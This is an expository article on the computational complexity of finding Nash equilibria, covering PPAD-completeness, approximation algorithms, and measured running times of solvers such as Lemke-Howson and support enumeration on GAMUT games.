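Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in the early 1990s for problems like this one. Its basic problem, End of a Line, takes as input two circuits, S for "successor" and P for "predecessor", which each map a string of m bits to a string of m bits. There is an arrow from u to v exactly when S(u) = v and P(v) = u. Each string therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. The all-zero string has no arrow in. The task is to find any *other* end of a path, or the all-zero string itself if it has no arrow out.

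Here is an example with three bits:

| String | S | P |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 011 | 000 |
| 011 | 101 | 000 |
| 101 | 110 | 011 |
| 110 | 110 | 101 |
| 001 | 111 | 001 |
| 111 | 111 | 001 |
| 010 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 010 | 010 |

One path runs from 000 through 011 and 101 to 110, another runs from 001 to 111, and 010 and 100 form a loop. The solutions are 110, 001 and 111. A solver may return any of them and does not have to follow the path from 000.

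With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ strings, so following the path from the all-zero string could take longer than the age of the universe, even though the circuits can be small. A faster algorithm would have to use the way the circuits are built, because an algorithm that can only run them needs exponentially many runs in the worst case. PPAD consists of all search problems that one can convert into End of a Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and one can also convert End of a Line into it in the same way.

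The Lemke-Howson algorithm shows that finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is in PPAD, as Rubinstein (2016) notes in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*. We fix a missing label and let each string describe a pair of bases, one for each polytope. If the pair has all the other labels, S performs the forward pivot and P the backward one. The sign of a determinant distinguishes the two directions. If a string does not describe such a pair, S and P return it unchanged. We encode the artificial equilibrium as the all-zero string and use the lexicographic rule to handle degenerate games.

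The other ends of paths are then exactly the equilibria, including those of index −1, which the Lemke-Howson algorithm cannot reach from (0, 0).

Finding an equilibrium of index +1 may be harder than finding an arbitrary one. This problem is complete for the class PPADS, in which a solution must be the end of a path, not the start of one. PPADS contains PPAD, but nobody knows whether it is strictly larger.

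### How a game can hide a path

In late 2005, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players. Two groups soon proved the same for three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two, so every problem in PPAD can be reduced in polynomial time to finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game. Many researchers had expected the two-player case to be easier, since zero-sum games are easy and two-player equilibria have rational probabilities.

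The proof starts from the circuits S and P and builds a game in three stages. The first stage turns the paths into thin tubes through a cube and defines a continuous function from the cube to itself. Outside the tubes, the function shifts every point in the same direction, and inside a tube it shifts points along the path. The construction blends these shifts so that they cancel only near the ends of the tubes. By Brouwer's theorem the function has a fixed point, and every fixed point, even an approximate one, gives an end of a path. The known path starts at the edge of the cube, where the construction can avoid a fixed point.

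The second stage computes this function with a large game in which each player has two moves, 0 and 1. The probability that a player chooses 1 represents a number, and small groups of players do the arithmetic. Farina (2024), in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part II)*, proves the correctness of a group that adds two numbers. Let x, y, z and w be the probabilities with which four players choose 1. The payoffs are:

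- The fourth player expects x + y from choosing 0 and z from choosing 1.
- The third player gets 1 for choosing a different move from the fourth player and 0 otherwise.

If z were greater than x + y, the fourth player would choose 1. The third player would then choose 0, so z would be 0, which cannot be greater than x + y. If z is less than x + y, the fourth player chooses 0 and the third player chooses 1, so z = 1. So in every equilibrium, z is the smaller of x + y and 1. Similar groups of players subtract, multiply by a constant and compare two numbers. When two numbers are equal, the comparison can return anything, so the construction evaluates the function at many nearby points and averages the results. Finally, it feeds the output back into the input, so an equilibrium of the whole game represents a fixed point.

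The last stage replaces the many small players with two large ones, who act like lawyers with many clients. The clients form two groups, and each client's payoff depends only on clients in the other group. Each lawyer represents one group, and a pure strategy is a choice of one client and a move for that client. A lawyer could ignore clients whose payoffs are low, so a side game with high stakes gives each lawyer a reason to pick all clients about equally often. With two lawyers, each client's payoff must be a sum of terms that each depend on one opponent. This rules out a set of clients that multiplies two unknown numbers, but the construction does not need one.

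### Asking for a particular equilibrium

PPAD-completeness concerns finding *some* equilibrium. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved that finding the one that the Lemke-Howson algorithm would return is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE consists of the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of NP. The Lemke-Howson algorithm needs little memory because it stores only the current tableau.

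Paths are so powerful because they can represent the run of any program on a computer with limited memory. The program can be rewritten so that each state of the computer has at most one possible predecessor, and its run is then a path that ends at the result. Goldberg and colleagues apply a version of the completeness proof to such paths and track which equilibrium the algorithm reaches. Their result holds even if the solver may return the equilibrium for any choice of missing label. It also applies to Harsanyi and Selten's linear tracing procedure and several other homotopy methods.

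This does not mean that the games are hard to solve. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, yet in 2015 John Fearnley and Savani proved that finding the solution the simplex method reaches with Dantzig's original pivot rule is PSPACE-complete.

Asking for an equilibrium with a stated property leads to NP-hardness, because now the answer can be no. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved the first results of this kind in 1989. A construction by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm covers many properties at once. It turns a formula with n variables into a symmetric game in which each player names a literal (such as "p is true" or "p is false"), a variable or a clause, or else passes. The payoffs are:

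| Player's own choice | Opponent names a literal | Opponent names a variable or clause | Opponent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1, or −2 if the two literals contradict each other | −2 | −2 |
| Variable | 2, or 2 − n if the literal is about this variable | −2 | −2 |
| Clause | 2, or 2 − n if the literal is in this clause | −2 | −2 |
| Pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both players passing is always an equilibrium. Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula and both players name its n true literals with probability 1/n each. Both then get 1. Switching to a variable would give 2 − n × 1/n = 1, and passing would also give 1. Naming a clause with k true literals would give 2 − k, which is at most 1 because every clause has at least one true literal. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is a second equilibrium. If the assignment violated a clause, naming that clause would give 2 instead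 of 1.

There are no other equilibria. When neither player passes, their payoffs add up to at most 2, and to exactly 2 only if both name literals that do not contradict each other. In every other case, at least one player would do better by passing. The moves that name variables ensure that each variable comes up with probability 1/n, so the literals must form a complete assignment.

It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a game has a second equilibrium, or one in which the players get more than 0. Li and colleagues add that it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium uses a given pure strategy. Counting equilibria is at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments of a formula, because this game has exactly one more equilibrium than the formula has satisfying assignments.

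### Approximate equilibria in quasi-polynomial time

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that there is always an ε-approximate equilibrium with a very simple form.

An exact equilibrium can be approximated by drawing k pure strategies at random from each player's mixed strategy and having each player mix evenly over the draws, counting repetitions. The average payoff of any one pure strategy against the opponent's sample is close to its expected payoff against the original mixed strategy, and the probability of a large error falls exponentially with k. Each player has n pure strategies, so a k proportional to the logarithm of n makes it likely that none of them has a large error. "Playing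 Large Games Using Simple Strategies" proves that k = 12 ln n / ε² is enough.

The equilibrium to sample from is unknown, but an algorithm can test every pair of samples of this size. This takes n^(O(log n/ε²)) steps, a quasi-polynomial number. If n is 1,024, then n³ is about a billion, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰ and 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. The method is of little practical use, because with 100 strategies and an error of 0.1, the formula requires 5,527 draws per player.

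Finding an approximate equilibrium with a constant error ε is thus probably not PPAD-complete. If it were, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, as Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng point out in *Computing Nash Equilibria*. They prove that the problem is PPAD-complete if the error must shrink as the game grows, even as slowly as 1/n^δ for a small constant δ. The problem is therefore hard even when the probabilities need not be exact.

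Rubinstein proved that if End of a Line takes exponential time, then for some small constant ε no algorithm can do much better than the quasi-polynomial search. This assumption is called the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD. The proof turns an End of a Line instance of size n into a game with about N = 2^√n strategies per player. Since log N is about √n, a running time of 2ⁿ is about N^(log N), which matches the search. The exact bound is N to the power (log N)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) goes to zero as the game grows.

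The older completeness proof does not give this result because neighboring points of the path lie so close together in the cube that a constant error would make them indistinguishable. Rubinstein first encodes each string with an error-correcting code, so that two successive strings differ in a constant fraction of their positions. The encoding creates another difficulty, since each small part of the game must now compute its share of the function from only about √n positions. Rubinstein makes this possible with probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which let a reader verify a long proof by looking at a few random places.

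### The best polynomial-time guarantees

Rubinstein's theorem does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms with a larger error. The simplest good one, by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, guarantees an error of at most 1/2. It picks any row, finds the column player's best response to it, and then finds the row player's best response to that column. The column player plays that column, and the row player plays each of the two rows with probability 1/2. Each player makes a best response half of the time and loses at most 1 otherwise.

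In the running example, starting from row 2 leads to column 2 and then to row 3. The row player gets 5.5 by mixing rows 2 and 3 evenly against column 2, but could get 6. The column player gets 2 but could get 2.5 from column 1. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the errors are about 0.08 and 0.13.

Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached 0.3393 + δ, where δ is an arbitrarily small positive number. Their algorithm starts from a pair of strategies and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the larger of the two players' possible gains. When no small change helps, it combines the resulting strategies with others from a linear program. This remained the best guarantee for about 15 years, until Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Markakis improved the last step in 2022 and reached 1/3 + δ. On some games, both algorithms do as badly as their guarantees allow, so a better analysis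 alone could not lower the bound.

The current record is about 0.30954 + δ, from *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026). The algorithm keeps the downhill search and adds new ways of mixing the strategies the search produces. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee.

In *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, Jaillet and Farina (2026) reach an approximation of 1 − 1/√2 + δ, or about 0.293, for symmetric games by solving only zero-sum games. Their first step alone gives 1/3. Let A be the row player's payoff matrix, and consider a zero-sum game with value v in which one player names two strategies i and j, the other names k, and the first player receives Aᵢₖ − Aₖⱼ.

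If both players of the original game use the second player's optimal strategy, neither can gain more than v by deviating, because v is the gap between the best payoff against that strategy and the lowest payoff it can earn. Alternatively, both can use a, the distribution from which the first player draws i. Let b be the distribution of j. Because the first player plays optimally, a earns at least v more against any strategy than that strategy earns against b. So a earns at least v against b, and therefore at least 2v against itself. Since no payoff exceeds 1, neither player can gain more than 1 − 2v. Either v or 1 − 2v is at most 1/3. Jaillet and Farina then repair the strategy by mixing in solutions of further zero-sum games, and 13 repairs are enough to reach 0.3.

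These errors are still large. In a game with payoffs between $0 and $100, an error of 0.31 means a player might be giving up $31. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for errors between the tiny constant in Rubinstein's theorem and 0.30954. A stricter definition limits the error of every pure strategy in the support, not just the average, and its guarantee is 1/2 + δ.

Equilibria are harder to approximate in games with more players. Again assuming ETH for PPAD, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that for every error below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium to within that error.

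### What changed in autumn 2026

The original exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false, and Anthropic followed with its own proof in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent of the new algorithms is proportional to n log log n/√(log n), according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). This is less than any constant multiple of n once n is large enough, but the factor log log n/√(log n) shrinks slowly and is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰.

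The new algorithms also apply to End of a Line, because a small circuit can check whether a string is the end of a path, and one can write this circuit as a 3SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the circuit's size. However, ETH for PPAD already allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of a power of log n, and the algorithms' saving is within this allowance. As Deng and colleagues note, the algorithms therefore do not contradict ETH for PPAD, and Rubinstein's lower bound stands.

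Some related results did rely on the original hypothesis, including a quasi-polynomial lower bound for finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff, which Tim Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) mention. The proof of this bound no longer works as it stands. But Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a false hypothesis can have true consequences. Brunner and colleagues show how to replace the original hypothesis with an older, weaker one from 1990, which says that no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. Under this hypothesis, the same kind of reduction still rules out a running time of N^((log N)^(1−ε)), which is only slightly weaker than the original bound.

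Another of OpenAI's October results supports the lower bounds. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy* (2015), by Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, conjectures that PPAD has a counterpart to the PCP theorem. According to the conjecture, even finding strategies that leave almost all players almost satisfied is PPAD-hard in many-player games, and the conversion from End of a Line barely increases the size of the problem. The paper derives a quasi-polynomial lower bound for two-player games from this conjecture, and Rubinstein then proved the bound without it. OpenAI proved the conjecture in "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", part of the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). This makes the simpler 2015 argument valid, still under the assumption that End of a Line takes exponential time.

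### Why random noise does not help

The simplex method also takes exponentially many steps on some inputs, and smoothed analysis explains why this rarely matters. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the input, and then small random noise changes every number in it. Spielman and Teng proved in 2001 that the expected running time of a version of the simplex method is then polynomial in the input size and 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. The bad inputs are isolated, so the noise moves the problem away from them.

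*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) shows that the Lemke-Howson algorithm does not run in polynomial time on average after noise is added to the payoffs, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. The argument applies to every algorithm. If some algorithm were fast on average after noise, we could find an approximate equilibrium of any game by adding noise of at most σ to each payoff and solving the noisy game exactly. The noise changes the expected payoff of every strategy by at most σ, so no player could gain more than 2σ in the original game by deviating from the equilibrium we found. With σ = 1/n, finding such an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

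The argument works because equilibrium problems stay hard even when we allow a small error. Linear programming is not hard in this way, so the argument does not apply to linear programs with noise.

In 2020, Shant Boodaghians, Joshua Brakensiek, Samuel Hopkins and Rubinstein proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard, under randomized reductions, even when the noise is increased to a constant size. They needed a different argument because an approximate equilibrium with a constant error can be found in quasi-polynomial time. Chen, Deng and Teng warn that hardness in the smoothed model does not mean that games are hard to solve in practice. Some games remain hard despite the noise, but they may be rare in applications.

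### Games of rank 1

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for zero-sum games and for games of rank 1. Bharat Adsul, Jugal Garg, Ruta Mehta and Milind Sohoni found one for games of rank 1 in 2011.

In such a game, A + B is the product abᵀ of a column vector and a row vector, so B = −A + abᵀ. The column player's expected payoff is therefore

xᵀBy = −xᵀAy + (xᵀa)(bᵀy).

Only the last term prevents us from using linear programming, so we replace xᵀa with a fixed number λ. The column player then receives λbⱼ for choosing column j, on top of a zero-sum payoff. Subtracting λbⱼ from the row player's payoffs in column j makes the game zero-sum without changing the row player's best responses. We can now solve the game. If the optimal x satisfies xᵀa = λ, the replacement made no difference, and we have an equilibrium of the original game.

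To find the right λ, we start with the interval from the smallest entry of a to the largest. xᵀa is at least λ at the lower end and at most λ at the upper end. We solve the game with λ at the midpoint, then keep the upper half if xᵀa is greater than λ and the lower half if it is smaller. Because the optimal strategies change without gaps as λ changes, each interval we keep contains a solution.

Theobald's game from an earlier section has A = [−28 −18; −8 −23] and B = [10 30; 20 15]. Here we can take a = (3, −2) and b = (−6, 4), so xᵀa is 3x₁ − 2x₂:

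| λ | Optimal x in the zero-sum game | 3x₁ − 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 1) | −2 |
| −1 | (1/5, 4/5) | −1 |
| 1/2 | (4/5, 1/5) | 2 |
| 7/4 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 3 |

The first and last columns agree at λ = −2, −1 and 3, which correspond to the game's three equilibria. The search begins with the interval from −2 to 3 and tests 1/2. Since 2 is greater than 1/2, it continues in the upper half and tests 7/4. It approaches λ = 3, the equilibrium on row 1 and column 2. The number of halvings needed for an exact answer grows polynomially with the number of digits in the payoffs.

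This method finds one equilibrium. Von Stengel showed in 2012 that a game of rank 1 can have exponentially many, so no polynomial-time algorithm can list them all.

A game of rank 2 has two numbers to match instead of one, so halving an interval no longer works. For any fixed rank, Ravi Kannan and Theobald found an algorithm for *approximate* equilibria that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. However, Mehta proved in 2014 that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games of rank 3 or more, though the proof leaves rank 2 open.

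## Measured running times on payoff tables

PPAD-completeness and the exponentially long Lemke-Howson paths concern the hardest games of each size. To see how the algorithms perform on other games, researchers have timed them on thousands of computer-generated ones. The running times depend heavily on the generator.

### Lemke-Howson on random games

The simplest way to generate a test game is to draw every payoff independently from the same uniform distribution. Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan (2008), in *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, ran the algorithm on 100,000 such games. The average number of pivots grew roughly as n⁷, where n is the number of strategies per player. Doubling n therefore multiplies the number of pivots by about 128, and each pivot also takes about four times as long.

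Path lengths vary widely. In 7.5 million runs on 20 by 20 games, the most common length was two steps, the minimum, but a quarter of the runs took 34 steps or more and some took over 200. Apart from the shortest paths, the lengths nearly follow geometric distributions, as they would if each further step had the same small chance of reaching an equilibrium. The expected number of remaining steps therefore hardly depends on how many a path has already taken.

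The length of a Lemke-Howson path depends heavily on the first label. When Codenotti and colleagues tried every label on each of 100,000 random 40 by 40 games, the shortest path never had more than 12 steps. The shortest path averaged about 2.8 steps, and this average did not grow with the size of the game. Paths for different labels are nearly unrelated, so a bigger game, which has more labels, offers more chances of a short path.

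The best label is not known in advance, so Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005), in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, follow the paths for all labels side by side, one pivot at a time, until one ends. This requires a separate tableau for each label. For a 1,000 by 1,000 game, the tableaux contain about four billion numbers, or 32 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

Codenotti and colleagues avoid this by trying the labels one after another and abandoning each path after a fixed number of pivots. Only the path for the last label runs to its end. The best limit was about 10 pivots for games of every size they tested. With this limit, the average number of pivots grew only linearly with n. The average times on a 2.6 GHz processor were:

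| Strategies per player | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 1.6 |
| 600 | 5.1 |
| 800 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 27.7 |
| 1,200 | 57.7 |

The running time grows faster than linearly because each pivot updates about n² numbers. It rises by a factor of 163 between 200 and 1,000 strategies, somewhat more than the factor of 125 that cubic growth would give. Without the limit on pivots, the same program could handle only games with up to a few hundred strategies per player.

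### Why random games have simple equilibria

Short paths are common because most random games have a pure equilibrium. In an n by n game, a given cell is the row player's best payoff in its column with probability 1/n and the column player's best payoff in its row with probability 1/n, so it is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n². With n² cells, a game has one pure equilibrium on average, and as n grows, the probability of at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

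With the right label, Lemke-Howson reaches a pure equilibrium in two steps. If neither player's equilibrium strategy is pure, at least four strategies must enter the basis, which takes at least four steps. For large games, the shortest path therefore averages at least 0.63 × 2 + 0.37 × 4 = 2.74 steps, close to the measured 2.8.

Even random games without a pure equilibrium usually have one in which each player uses few strategies. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* cites a 2007 theorem by Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta for games with uniformly or normally distributed payoffs. The probability that such a game has an equilibrium in which each player uses just two strategies is 1 − O(1/log n), which slowly approaches 1 as n grows. An algorithm that tries small supports first can often solve these games in polynomial time on average.

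*Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) proves a similar result for games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Its algorithm first tests all pairs of supports up to a small size and runs Lemke-Howson only if none of them gives an equilibrium. Lemke-Howson may take exponentially many steps, but it is needed so rarely that the average running time is polynomial.

This is consistent with the earlier result that equilibria remain hard to find after random noise is added to the payoffs, because here the whole game is random and no adversary can design it to require a large support.

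### Searching small supports first

Porter and colleagues based a method on this observation. It tests pairs of supports of equal size, smallest first, and tries pairs of unequal size only if all of these fail. For each pair, a linear program checks whether some probabilities on the two supports form an equilibrium.

Before solving any linear program, the code removes strategies that cannot be best responses. Suppose the row player in the running example uses only rows 1 and 3. Column 1 gives the column player 3 against both rows, while column 2 gives 2 and 0. Column 2 is therefore worse against every mixture of these rows, so the code can skip this support without calculating any probabilities.

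This pruning is very effective for small supports. If the row player mixes two rows of a random game, the program discards column j when another column gives the column player a higher payoff in both rows. Of 300 random columns, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/300 ≈ 6.3 survive. This leaves an average of about 19 pairs of columns to consider, instead of 44,850.

Porter and colleagues compared this support search with Gambit's version of Lemke-Howson on random games with 100 to 1,000 strategies per player. They generated 20 games of each size and allowed 30 minutes per game. The support search solved every game. Lemke-Howson solved no games with more than 600 strategies per player and ran out of time on some games with 100.

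Differences between the implementations explain part of this gap. The support search used CPLEX, a fast commercial solver, while Gambit used slower numerical software and always started with the row player's first strategy. The later program by Codenotti and colleagues solved random 1,000 by 1,000 games in half a minute by trying more labels.

*Local Search Methods for Finding a Nash Equilibrium in Two-Player Games* (Ceppi, Gatti and colleagues, 2010) combines support enumeration with local search, which changes a candidate support a little at a time. Porter and colleagues had suggested such a search but warned that a failed support doesn't indicate which neighboring support to try next.

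### The GAMUT collection

Most early tests used only uniformly random games. For *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues looked at several hundred books and papers to see which games researchers study. They identified 122 sets of games and wrote 35 generators, which they released in 2004 as the GAMUT collection. It includes models of competing firms, location games and the traveler's dilemma, in which two travelers claim compensation for identical lost luggage and whoever claims less earns a bonus.

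The simple generator draws payoffs independently and uniformly, so it has probability zero of producing a game in any of the 122 sets. In a zero-sum game, for example, every entry of B must equal the negative of the corresponding entry of A.

Porter and colleagues ran the support search and Lemke-Howson on 300 by 300 games from GAMUT, with 100 games of each type and a limit of 30 minutes. The support search had the lower median time on every type they reported. On the games each method solved, it was often 10 to 100 times faster than Lemke-Howson. It solved fewer games than Lemke-Howson only on location games, where it solved six fewer.

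However, most types of games in GAMUT usually have a pure equilibrium, which the support search finds in its first step. Porter and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the algorithm's success reflects the structure of the games researchers study as much as its own quality. Lemke-Howson also tended to find equilibria with fairly small supports, averaging at most about 10 of each player's 300 strategies.

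### Games without small supports

Both methods do badly when the players' interests conflict without being exactly opposed. GAMUT's covariant games draw payoffs at random, with a chosen correlation ρ between the two players' payoffs in each cell. At ρ = 1 the players always receive the same payoff, at ρ = 0 their payoffs are independent, and at ρ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

Porter and colleagues found that neither the support search nor Lemke-Howson solved any 300 by 300 game with ρ = −0.9. Games change from easy to hard between ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.3 for the support search, and at values about 0.3 higher for Lemke-Howson. Codenotti and colleagues found the longest average paths at ρ = −0.7, where equilibria typically use slightly less than half of the strategies. Their limit on pivots is unlikely to help with these games, because few paths are short.

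Conflicting interests make pure equilibria rare. In a zero-sum game, a cell is a pure equilibrium if it is the largest entry in its column of A and the smallest in its row. A random n by n zero-sum game has such a cell with probability (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, about 1 in 9,000 for n = 10. Supports containing about half the strategies are also the most numerous, and a 300 by 300 game has about 10¹⁷⁸ pairs of supports of size 150. Linear programming avoids searching over supports at exactly ρ = −1 but does not apply at ρ = −0.9.

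*An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games* (Fearnley, Igwe and Savani, 2015) added several types of games that generally have no pure equilibrium. In a Blotto game, each player divides soldiers among several hills and wins a hill by sending more soldiers than the opponent. In a ranking game, each player chooses how much effort to make, which reduces their payoff, and the player with the higher score wins a prize. The study also includes tournament games, which are win-lose games built from the results of a random tournament, and random unit vector games.

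The table shows the percentage of games solved within 15 minutes for a selection of these types. The sizes are the numbers of strategies per player for square games, and the other games have roughly as many payoffs:

| Type of game | Lemke-Howson: 100 | 300 | 1,000 | Support enumeration: 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 100 | 73 | 17 | 88 | 80 | 56 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 100 | 75 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
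| Covariant, ρ = −0.1 | 100 | 50 | 4 | 82 | 62 | 24 |
| Covariant, ρ = −0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blotto with four hills, ρ = 0.9 | 76 | 52 | 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Ranking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tournament | 16 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Random unit vector | 100 | 96 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibria of ranking games have medium-sized supports. Support enumeration cannot reach these in time, but Lemke-Howson needs only a linear number of pivots. The traveler's dilemma has a pure equilibrium, which support enumeration finds immediately, while Lemke-Howson may start with a label that leads to it slowly.

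Fearnley and colleagues' support enumeration program solved 56 percent of random games with 1,000 strategies, close to the 63 percent that should have a pure equilibrium. Porter and colleagues solved all their games of this size, but their program pruned supports, while Fearnley and colleagues describe their own as a brute-force search.

Fearnley and colleagues left out the games constructed to have exponentially long Lemke-Howson paths. Those games contain a few very large payoffs, so rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 leaves nearly all the others close to zero. After rescaling, a 30 by 30 example has a pair of pure strategies from which neither player can gain more than 1.63 × 10⁻¹⁰ by switching strategies, so it is very easy to solve approximately. Above 16 by 16, the games also need more precision than floating-point arithmetic provides.

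Approximation algorithms handled much larger games than the exact methods did. On random 2,000 by 2,000 games, the algorithm that guarantees an error of at most 0.3393 took about four minutes, and its average error rounded to 0.00. Across all game types, it ran out of time on 17 percent of games, and its worst error was 0.14, on a Blotto game. The simple algorithm that guarantees an error of at most 1/2 took almost no time on the random games but had an average error of 0.35.

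Random tests can miss bad cases even for the better algorithm. Fearnley and colleagues searched for one with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines the worst games found so far. The search produced a 5 by 5 game on which the better algorithm's error was 0.3385, just below its guaranteed upper bound. Another approximation algorithm had an error of only 0.024 on the same game.

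### Mixed-integer programming

Lemke-Howson and support search return whichever equilibrium they reach first. In 2005, Tuomas Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Vincent Conitzer proposed using mixed-integer programming instead, which lets the user ask for a particular one. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Give each row i a variable bᵢ that must be 0 or 1. Let u be the row player's best payoff and D the difference between the largest and smallest entries of A. The constraints for row i are

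xᵢ ≤ 1 − bᵢ and 0 ≤ u − (Ay)ᵢ ≤ Dbᵢ.

If bᵢ is 1, the row player does not play row i, and its payoff may be less than u. If bᵢ is 0, row i must be a best response. These constraints, similar ones for the columns, and the condition that probabilities add up to 1 describe exactly the equilibria of the game.

The program can maximize any linear objective, such as the total payoff u + v, where v is the column player's best payoff. In the running example, the three equilibria have totals of 6, about 5.67 and 6.4, so the program returns the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3. Lemke-Howson returns the pure equilibrium with a total of 6 for three of the five possible first labels.

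A solver first lets each bᵢ be a fraction, which gives an ordinary linear program and an upper bound on the total payoff. It then picks one strategy and creates two versions of the problem, one in which nobody plays that strategy and one in which it must be a best response. The solver repeats this for each version, discarding any whose upper bound is no higher than the total payoff of an equilibrium already found. In the worst case the number of versions is exponential, as expected, since finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

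Sandholm and colleagues tested mixed-integer programming on 150 by 150 games from GAMUT. Fearnley and colleagues report that it did better than Lemke-Howson but much worse than support enumeration. According to Codenotti and colleagues, Lemke-Howson was the fastest of the three when the equilibria had medium-sized supports. Mixed-integer programming is therefore most useful when it matters which equilibrium is found.

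### The global Newton method in the GAMUT tests

Nudelman and colleagues tested the global Newton method on games with 6 players and 5 strategies each, which have 93,750 payoffs, and on games with 18 players and 2 strategies each. They drew 100 games from each of 22 types and set a limit of 30 minutes. They did not run the method on two-player games because it is very similar to Lemke-Howson there and the available program was not optimized for them.

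On the six-player games, the global Newton method ran out of time in 36.5 percent of cases. Simplicial subdivision, an older method that follows a path through a grid of small simplices, ran out of time in 24.7 percent. On the 18-player games, the global Newton method ran out of time in most cases.

The two methods often failed on different six-player games. Simplicial subdivision was faster on 67.2 percent of games and the global Newton method on 24.7 percent, so at least one of them finished on about 92 percent. Part of the difference arises because Gambit removed dominated strategies before running simplicial subdivision, while the global Newton program did not. Removing them is enough to solve some types of games completely.

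Porter and colleagues also ran the global Newton method on random six-player games with three to eight strategies per player. Neither it nor simplicial subdivision solved any of the games with seven or eight strategies, while support search solved most of them. The correlation between the players' payoffs had little effect on the global Newton method but a larger effect on the other two methods.

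Newer methods outperform both path-following methods on games with several players. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares its algorithm with only two newer solvers because these had already outperformed the classical methods in Gambit.

### Software and exact arithmetic

Four programs cover most of the methods for payoff tables:

| Program | Methods for two-player tables | Arithmetic | Main limits |
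|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | Enumeration, Lemke-Howson, linear programming, global Newton method | Exact or floating-point, depending on the method | Its global Newton program is experimental |
| lrsnash | Vertex enumeration | Exact | Slow when the polytopes have many vertices |
| Game Theory Explorer | Enumeration of all equilibria, in a web browser | Exact | Best suited to small games |
| Nashpy | Support enumeration, vertex enumeration, Lemke-Howson | Floating-point | Rounding errors and degenerate games |

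The Gambit Project warns that nobody has tested its global Newton program extensively. Ickstadt and colleagues construct games with very many equilibria that can serve as test cases for programs that find all equilibria, such as lrsnash.

Li and colleagues tested the Lemke-Howson implementation in Nashpy, a Python library, on games with 10, 100 and 1,000 strategies per player. It sometimes failed to return a valid pair of strategies even for random 10 by 10 games. Small changes to the payoffs, the usual remedy for degeneracy, rarely helped, and the failures persisted even with 128-bit numbers. The group's own support enumeration program was fast on random 10 by 10 games but ran out of time in all other cases.

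Li and colleagues conclude that neither algorithm is practical, especially for large games. But Fearnley and colleagues used a C implementation of Lemke-Howson that breaks ties with the lexicographic rule, and it solved every random 100 by 100 game in their sample. The failures on 10 by 10 games therefore come from the implementation, not the algorithm.

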